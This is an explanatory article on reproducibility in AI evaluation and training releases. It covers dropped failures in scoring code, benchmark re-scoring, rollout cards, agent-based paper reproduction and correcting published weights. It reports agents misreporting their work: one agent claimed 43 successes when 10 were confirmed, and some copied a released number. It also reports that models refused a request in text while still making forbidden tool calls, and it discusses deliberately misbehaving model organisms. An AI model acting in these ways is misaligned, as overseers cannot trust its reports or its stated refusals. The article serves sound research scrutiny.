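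For example, SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair software, deletes a task from its results file if the run stops early, such as when it has cost too much. FastChat, which computes the MT-Bench score, assigns −1 when it can't read the judge's verdict, then drops these cases before averaging. Leaving cases out can change a score a lot. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and another 20 crash, it scores 40% with the crashes counted as failures and 50% without them.

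The people who wrote the audit also wrote the proposal it supports and designed the rubric, which is strict in places. Inspect AI, the evaluation library of Britain's AI Security Institute, shows errors for each sample by default, but the audit still counts it among the 50 because an optional mode hides them. The rubric also penalizes trainers for skipping groups of answers that all received the same reward, although some algorithms do this deliberately and it doesn't change an evaluation score. The word "none" therefore depends partly on the rubric. The broader finding, that most of this code drops failures without a visible count, is easier to trust because each label refers to particular lines of code that anyone can read. The sample was hand-picked, so it can't show how common the problem is in all published code.

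Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies in how programs report results: 22 in task success, 9 in costs or token counts and 6 in timing. In one of the clearest, a single request to an Anthropic model counted as 130,213 input tokens under one convention and 260,421 under another, which counted the cached tokens twice.

Other entries are weaker. The paper classifies only 5 of the 37 as concerning the same output, submission or request. One of these five is a gap of 15.6 percentage points between SWE-agent and Agentless, both using GPT-4o. These are two different systems, and reporting accounted for only 2.3 points of the gap in a later experiment in the same paper. The list also includes a speed test by OpenRLHF's developers in which TRL took 3.1 times as long, which is a difference in speed rather than in reporting.

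### Scoring the same outputs again

The re-scoring experiment is stronger evidence, because it keeps the models' outputs fixed and changes only the scoring rule.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, programming | Different test programs | 0.6 |
| GPQA, science questions | Different ways to extract the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Missing solutions counted as failures or left out | 2.3, in the gap between two systems |
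| BrowseComp, web research | Fixed rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench, customer service with tools | Final database state or the tool calls made | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench, machine learning contests | Better than the median or a gold medal | 20.9 |

The largest change is the least worrying because the two thresholds measure different things. Of the same contest entries, 34.2% beat the median and 13.3% would have won gold, and a paper that names its threshold won't mislead readers. The τ-bench result matters more because both rules are meant to measure whether the model completed the task, yet changing the rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For short answers and single programs, the choice of rule made little difference.

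Saved outputs also let researchers ask new questions without running the model again. Masters and colleagues looked at 4,855 responses from GAP, a safety benchmark for models that use tools, that would be judged safe from their text alone. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the model made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of these it had refused the request in its text.

This analysis is probably less new than they suggest. The original paper, *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents*, already includes both labels in its data file. The analysis is still a good example of why safety researchers should publish tool calls as well as text.

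### What a rollout card contains and costs

A rollout card is a folder with a fixed structure. It contains a file of general information with hashes of the contents, and five record files that cover:

- events, such as messages, tool calls and their results
- tasks and the part of the system that worked on each
- dependencies between tasks
- annotations, such as labels or notes on redaction
- changes, each with the old value, the new value and the reason

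These come with a list of every scoring rule behind a published number. For each rule, a "drops manifest" records which fields the rule used and which rollouts it excluded. If a score leaves out 20 crashed rollouts, a reader can find them and count them as failures instead.

The storage needed depends mainly on the task. The published cards take 2 to 5 KB per question for single-answer tests, 91 KB per conversation for τ-bench and 4 MB per run for a benchmark with several cooperating agents. At these sizes, the million rollouts of a TL;DR run would need 2 to 5 GB, about as much as one copy of the 1B policy. A million τ-bench conversations would need 91 GB, and a million of the multi-agent runs 4 TB. In such cases, a developer can publish a random sample with the total number of rollouts and failures. Masters and colleagues did not record how long it took to create the cards.

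A rollout card can't reveal runs that the developer left out. It also doesn't prevent anyone from choosing the most flattering score, although it makes the choice easier to notice.

### Who does the checking

Library maintainers mostly check whether the training code works. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 reinforcement learning libraries. It lists 13 with some way to measure a model's abilities, 5 with a way to decide whether to accept a new version, and none with a way to audit that version for unsafe behavior. Researchers who make a safety claim therefore have to supply their own audit.

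Conference reviewers usually rely on a checklist in which authors declare what they have released. The checklist can remind authors to publish their code, but it doesn't show that the code runs.

Independent groups have the time to reproduce a published run. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began by asking participants to pick a paper and try to reproduce it, and courses such as one at the University of Amsterdam used the challenge for teaching. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the challenge is now an official track of the conference, so participants can publish their reproductions at a leading venue.

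AI agents can check far more papers than people can. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, a public challenge asked participants to have coding agents reproduce papers from ICML, another large conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports results for 2,226 papers. An automated judge rated 51% of them as having at least one confirmed claim and 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. Teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of the reported errors were real, such as a loss function that differed between paper and code, but reviewers found that some of the refutations were wrong.

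The reports varied greatly in quality. One, by JIghomena in the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, concerns a paper on how a model's honesty changes during reinforcement learning. The experiment gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five mathematics problems, and the model solved two. The experiment didn't train a model or test honesty, so it is not evidence for or against the paper.

The rules allowed such small substitutes only if the real experiment was unavailable or infeasible, and Hugging Face (2026) told participants to label them clearly. Money may have been one obstacle. The first 750 participants could get $20 of GPU credit (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026), which covers less than half of one 1B PPO run at the price assumed earlier.

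### RECLAIM: how often agents succeed

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, it fixed in advance one number to reproduce, a tolerance, and a limit of up to 96 hours on an H100 GPU. The number came from the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the paper's main claim. Four agents each tried every paper once, using whatever its authors had released.

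| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| Data, no code | 33 | 15% |

The agents reproduced 73 results in 400 attempts. They succeeded in 60 of the 268 attempts with code (22%) and 13 of the 132 without it (10%). This supports releasing code, but the groups contain different papers, and those without code may also have been harder to reproduce. The benefit of adding weights is less certain. The best agent's drop from 41% to 27% could be due to chance, and the other three did about equally well with and without weights. No group had weights but no code, so the study doesn't measure the benefit of releasing weights alone.

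A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from their logs and saved outputs. People also graded the 396 attempts that started, and their verdicts agreed with the model's with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of the model's positive verdicts that people confirmed with the share of people's positive verdicts that the model also gave. If both shares were 0.82, people would have rejected about 13 of the 73 attempts that the model graded as successes. Only one person graded each attempt, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

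| Main reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the release | 9 |

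Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of computing time was rarely the problem. Each attempt cost about $12, which works out to $66 per confirmed success.

Developers can prevent some of these failures. For 7 papers, the model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the one in the paper, and an agent can't tell which is right. Developers should state which checkpoint produced each result and provide one command that computes the published number. In 58 of the 73 successful attempts, the agent ran the authors' own script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones. Papers should also include the computing time, which Salunkhe and colleagues could take directly from only 20 of the 100 papers.

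The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, so its success rates don't measure the best current agents. The 41% figure comes from only 34 attempts, so its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 58%.

### What an agent's result establishes

If an agent runs a paper's code and gets the published number, the release is complete enough to use and the number was not a typing error. Like any rerun, this would not catch a mistake in the code. In RECLAIM, the agent may also have reproduced only the smallest experiment in the paper. If the claim is that reinforcement learning made a 70B model deceptive, a matching result from a 1B model only partly supports it.

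An agent's failure is even harder to interpret. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have people repeat the experiments on the same computers, so in the 76 cases where the agent ran the right experiment but didn't match the reported number, the cause could be the agent, the hardware, a different seed or an error in the paper. Such a failure is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't refute the paper.

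The agent's own verdict is not enough in either case. Agents reported 128 successes, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overcounted, reporting 43 when the grader confirmed 10, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, reporting 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Anyone who relies on an agent's check should therefore ask for the commands, logs and outputs, and recompute the final number from them.

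### Reasons to hold something back

It is reasonable to publish fewer checkpoints of a large model to save money, but cost is a poor reason to omit the failed seeds of a 1B model.

**Private data** is harder to deal with because real conversations can identify people even without their names, and a model trained on those conversations may repeat parts of them. The developer can publish a redacted version, the number of records removed and the code that removed them. Outsiders can then run the pipeline, although they won't get exactly the same model.

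Licences may prohibit passing on the data, or restrict models trained on it. A developer can often publish identifiers instead, with a script that fetches the data from its source, but the script works only while the source keeps the data online.

Misuse matters most for models deliberately trained to behave badly. The risk depends on what the weights let someone do that public models don't. A version of Llama that flatters its users gives an attacker little, since anyone can train one cheaply. A capable model without its safeguards, or a set of working attacks, could do real harm. The training data can then be more dangerous than the weights, because others can use it to train a stronger model. Even a harmless model organism needs a clear name and a warning, so that nobody uses it as an ordinary assistant.

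Gated access is a compromise in which users must identify themselves or wait for approval before downloading the files. It excludes many of the people and programs that might check the release. Salunkhe and colleagues counted files behind a permission request as unavailable, and Masters and colleagues could not examine two gated datasets. A developer who approves each request by hand can also turn away critics, and a reviewer who wants to stay anonymous can't apply.

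The developer can avoid some of this damage by restricting access to the weights alone and publishing their hashes, the code, the evaluation outputs and the rules for approving access. A researcher who gets access a year later can then use the hashes to confirm that the files are still the ones the paper describes. An independent institute could also hold a copy of the weights and run tests for others.

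### Correcting a release

When developers find a mistake, as AuditBench's reportedly did, the simplest response is to upload new weights under the same name. But then users who load the default version get a different model without knowing it, and users who pinned the old revision never hear about the mistake.

1. **Keep the old revision.** Give it a permanent tag such as `v1.0` and upload the corrected files as `v1.1`. Other researchers need the old weights to find out whether the mistake affected their results.
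2. **Label it.** Put a notice at the top of the model card with both full commit hashes, the mistake and the results it affects.
3. **Publish the difference.** Include the changed lines of code, the changed data and the scores of both versions in the same evaluation.
4. **Notify users.** Post on the repository's discussion page, update the paper and write to the authors of studies and models that built on the release.

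Rollout cards apply the same principle to data. Nobody may overwrite a record of a change, so a correction appears as a new entry and a deletion leaves a marker.

The following notice covers steps 2 and 3. The values are invented, and a real notice needs the full hashes.

```yaml
correction:
  date: 2026-10-05
  affected_revision: 7be20c91     # v1.0, still available
  corrected_revision: d3f48a06    # v1.1
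  fault: reward function returned 0 when it timed out on long answers
  extent: 6.2% of rollouts, in all four seeds
  accuracy: {v1.0: 61.4, v1.1: 63.0}   # mean of four seeds, same questions
  affected_results: accuracy and answer length
  unaffected_results: SFT baseline
```

The two accuracies come from separate training runs, so part of the 1.6-point difference may be due to chance. The developer should therefore retrain every seed and publish the individual scores. Retraining one seed and comparing it with the old average would not show how the mistake affected accuracy.

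If published files have to be taken down, for example because they contain private data, the developer has to remove them from the repository's history. Otherwise anyone can still download them from an earlier commit. Rewriting the history changes the commit hashes that other researchers recorded, so the developer should post a notice that lists the old hashes and explains why the files were removed.

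Notifying users is the hardest step because a download counter doesn't show who they are. With gated access, the developer already has a list of people to contact.
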